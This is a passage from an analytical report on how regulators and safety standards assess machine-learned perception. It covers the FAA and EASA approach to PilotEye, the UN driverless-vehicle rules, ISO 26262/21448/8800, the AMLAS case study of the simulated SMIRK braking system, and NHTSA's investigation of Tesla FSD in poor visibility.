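- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For a taxiing network, the verifier results on brightness and noise would be evidence about the fifth characteristic, and a table of its errors in each condition would be evidence about the third.

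Developers can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still end up with a network that relies on the grass edge, which is a good argument for testing the finished network. But those tests would reveal the fault only if they included a runway of a different width. Both approaches therefore need someone to list runway width as a condition and collect images that vary in it. The advantage of the process is that an auditor can notice the missing condition before anyone has trained a network.

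If the FAA and EASA continue to differ, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. The two authorities have agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

### Whether any perception system has been certified

The leading candidate for approval is PilotEye, a system by Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne that uses cameras and a neural network to detect other aircraft. According to the developers' account in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time. The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, by Warwick, gave early 2025. AIN (2025) reported in June that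 the authorities had completed two of four audits and that certification at level C should follow by the end of the year. In October 2025, AOPA described the system as still in certification. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detector.

As of early October 2026, no certificate for PilotEye or any other learned perception system appears to have been announced. Daedalean has also applied to EASA for approval of a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. AIN (2025) says both authorities were willing to treat it as a test case. According to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, EASA had expected another kind of product to come before traffic detection, possibly a system to warn pilots of runway overruns.

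The detector's developers are seeking approval while the rules are still being written, so these delays do not show that it works badly. A certificate for PilotEye would also be little evidence that a network can safely steer a taxiing aircraft, because the pilot can still see a glider that PilotEye misses, as in an aircraft without the system. If a network that steers the aircraft misplaces the centreline, the aircraft moves off it unless something else intervenes.

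### Objections from researchers and pilots

Werner and colleagues object that EASA sets objectives without naming the tools or methods to achieve them. Their method uses a series of tables to derive a component's ODD from the operational domain. For a collision-avoidance task, it produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work had, though they acknowledge that it meets only some of EASA's objectives. The method would be harder to apply to a camera than to that task, which has a few numerical inputs, because no table of conditions fully determines what an image will look like.

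The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects on more basic grounds. In its comments to Halldale, it argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also wants learned systems to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, these demands would exclude every network discussed here, since even the sign reader could not meet the traceability and coverage objectives directly. EASA is less strict and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where developers cannot fully explain a network's internal logic.

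The pilots' association makes its strongest case about conditions outside the ODD, where it warns that a learned system may stop giving answers or give invented ones without alerting the crew. A pilot can compensate if the system stops giving answers, but may follow a plausible centreline that it still displays in fog. EASA proposes to address this danger with monitoring and explanations for the crew, but the monitor can warn them only if it detects that the fog is unfamiliar.

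The association also insists on pilots' collective consent to the use of data they generate, a share of any commercial benefit, and a ban on using the data beyond the system originally certified. This could make complete datasets harder to build, because recordings from aircraft in service are among the few practical sources of images of rare conditions. Under such a ban, a developer could not use recordings of foggy approaches made for one certified system to train the next.

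## How road-vehicle rules and standards treat learned perception

Countries differ on whether a car maker has to show its perception evidence to anyone before selling a car. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the first one goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts if it later finds a defect.

### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

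For type approval, the manufacturer gives an authority documents and a representative vehicle to test and, once approved, may sell any number of identical vehicles. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards but does not approve cars before sale. It can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. NHTSA may therefore not receive evidence about how a camera performs in fog until after people have crashed in those conditions.

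On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human driver, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their simulators must meet credibility criteria. Auditors check how the company manages safety, and the company must keep monitoring and reporting performance after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on "safety assurance" rather than explicit performance metrics. With no required detection rate in fog, for example, a manufacturer has to argue that its perception is good enough.

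The forum added the same rules to two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approved vehicles without further checks, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement and voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

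The rules take effect about one month after the vote, according to WAM, or in January 2027, according to a UN official who spoke to AFP. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which normally allows at least six months for objections. On that timetable, the regulation was adopted but not yet in force at the end of 2026.

The European Union backed the UN rules and already had its own. Since 2022, its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed type approval of fully automated vehicles, at first only in small series (up to 1,500 of a type per year for passenger cars).

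American federal policy in late 2026 mainly aimed to remove regulatory obstacles. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes a 23 October proposal to relax some lighting rules and drop unnecessary requirements for manual controls in self-driving vehicles. The proposal would not require any evidence about perception. NHTSA also scheduled a workshop for early December on exemptions, guidance and updates to the standards.

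### What the standards ask about training data

Engineers use several voluntary standards to build the safety argument. Suppose a car's camera network fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a network's weights. It grades these hazards from A to D according to how severe, frequent and controllable they are. The standard was written for conventional hardware and software, so it gives little help in judging a training set.

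ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended function is not good enough, as when a network works exactly as trained but still misses a pedestrian. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and either show that the system responds acceptably or change it. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the estimated chance of meeting an unknown one is small enough. The standard lets the company decide what evidence shows this, including which images to collect.

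ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with learned components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) list its four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data for training and tests, analysing safety, and verification and validation. Each phase produces evidence for an assurance argument. However, they point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not set the safety requirements the system must meet. For example, a developer must specify the low-sun images in its dataset, but there is no rule for how many are enough.

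UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many points for developers and independent assessors to address, including the quality and coverage of training data, but sets no numerical pass mark.

### AMLAS stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), provides a process and reusable argument patterns for the safety case of a learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole method to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published all 34 pieces of evidence the method calls for. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, Pro-SiVIC.

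The first stage sets the scope. In SMIRK, radar detects any object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network then uses camera images to classify the object as a person or not. If it is classified as a person, the car brakes at full power unless an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor or a set of simple plausibility rules rejects the result. The team identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake for something else, which the driver cannot counteract.

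The team deliberately chose ideal conditions for the ODD. The vehicle drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

In the second stage, developers turn the hazards into measurable requirements for the network. The requirements for SMIRK include detecting pedestrians within 80 m in at least 93% of images and locating them to within 50 cm.

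For the third stage, which covers data, Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. To be relevant, images must show the road from the car's camera and stay within the ODD. To be complete, the dataset must cover every listed type of pedestrian, distances from 10 to 100 m and partly hidden people. The balance requirements concern age and sex. The accuracy requirements apply to the labels; for example, no box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest one that contains the whole person.

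They then simulated eight people, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. AMLAS requires separate datasets for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification, and the team divided the people among them. The training images show two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Geometric shapes such as cubes and cones represented objects that should not trigger the brake. This division prevents near-copies of one person from appearing in both the training and verification data, but the road, light and simulator stay the same.

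The fourth stage covers training and ends with the developers' own tests. In the fifth, engineers from another company, who had not worked on the network, tested it on 208,884 verification images. The sixth stage puts the network into the complete system. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian, avoiding a collision in 23, and never braked for a shape. In the two collisions, the pedestrian started no more than 20 m from the car.

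### What the verification results show

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. The table gives the main results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
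| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% (3% in the test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row does not support their conclusion. The written requirement allows the network to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete system, at 2.3%, meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The difference may be an error in one of the two documents, but an assessor would have to resolve the discrepancy before accepting the safety case.

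The monitor causes this failure. The network produces too many false detections without it, but adding it raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, the monitor adds 2,762 misses over all distances, and 92% of them are images of the construction worker. His miss rate rises from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the business woman's hardly changes. This is probably because nobody in the training images wore work clothes, so the monitor sometimes treated him as an unfamiliar object.

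SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, so a single bad image could cancel braking for a road worker. This problem did not appear in the system tests, but only four of the 25 runs included a road worker.

Three people are also a very small sample, no matter how many images show them. Even if developers had chosen three people at random and found no problems with any of them, up to 63% of people could still cause problems, according to the calculation behind the rule of three.

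### A new simulator or a real road

SMIRK's written safety case would need few changes if the simulator were replaced. The ODD lists the road, weather and speed but not the image source, and the old training images would still have the right format and viewpoint. However, the test results all come from one simulator. In LARD 2.0, the runway detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on images from every other program, and SMIRK's network could also do poorly on images from a new simulator.

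The monitor is even more sensitive to a change of simulator. It judges each image by how accurately it can reconstruct that image, and the team set the error threshold using Pro-SiVIC images. If another simulator draws grass in finer detail, the reconstruction error could exceed the threshold in every image, so the car would never brake. A developer who changed simulators would need to repeat stages three to six, although the hazards and most of the requirements would still apply.

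Real images would raise further problems. People would have to label them, whereas Pro-SiVIC supplies exact labels. A person 0.5 m wide is about 6 pixels wide at 80 m in SMIRK's camera, so the 10% tolerance on boxes is roughly half a pixel. The objects that should not trigger the brake would be deer, bins and road signs instead of cubes. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples, and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

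In a project on driverless trains, Zeller and Schnitzer were also unable to show that the gap between synthetic and real data was under control, and they knew of no publication that had shown this sufficiently. They doubt that anyone can tell whether SMIRK's argument is complete, because it is huge even for such a restricted ODD.

A first test on real images could be small. The team could photograph volunteers on a quiet country road in clear weather and run the network without retraining it. If the network had no trouble with any of 43 randomly chosen people, the team could be 95% confident that it has trouble with fewer than 7% of people. The test would not show whether 7% is acceptable, because SMIRK's required accuracy of 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which the team checked in its own simulator, and not from a target for deaths or injuries.

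### An investigation of cameras in poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows what a regulator can learn about a vehicle's perception after it is sold. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The 2026 UN rules do not cover such systems.

From mid-2021, Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added software to detect when the cameras could not see well. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and began an engineering analysis. This step is required before any recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

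NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Such an alert comes too late, because at 30 m/s a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 60 m before braking. Tesla's analysis found that an updated version of the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency planned to examine six more incidents.

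On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the evidence that a type-approval authority might have wanted before sale. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which conditions it cannot recognise, and how long it takes to warn the driver. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

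Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the news site Electrek. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that 3,203,754 vehicles were covered, but gave no outcome. Outsiders can check little of this, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

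The nine crashes do not show how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not give a crash rate for those conditions.

### Comparison with aviation

Under European road rules, as in aviation, an authority judges the evidence before the product enters service. In the United States, an aircraft developer has to agree with the FAA on how to show that a learned component is safe, but a car maker can put a camera network on public roads on its own judgement. Tesla, for example, did not have to prove to NHTSA in advance that its cameras worked in glare. NHTSA has to establish a defect afterwards, and two years after opening the case it had not reached a conclusion.

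Aviation also has firmer numerical targets. For a large airliner, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. The UN standard for road vehicles, a competent human driver, is harder to measure, though it is easier to understand. German drivers cover at least 250 million km per death, the figure Gottschalk and colleagues used. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle matches that rate would take about 750 million km without a death. Neither industry has a reliable way to turn its target into a permitted error rate for a perception network in a particular kind of weather.

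Carmakers can learn more from vehicles in service than aircraft developers can, because millions of cars meet rare conditions that a few test aircraft might not encounter for years. The UN rules require manufacturers to record safety-relevant data and report on performance, which could reveal conditions missing from the training set. In aviation, EASA will at first accept only networks that have finished learning before they enter service, and European pilots want to restrict the use of data from their flights.

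Fast updates weaken this advantage, because evidence about one version of a network may not hold for the next. Tesla can change the software in cars already on the road. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the improved detection software or which cars had it. In the July letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a word engineers normally use for things that stop working after an update. Retraining a network on crashes in glare could cause regressions in rain or at night, much as the added intersection images made TaxiNet worse overall.
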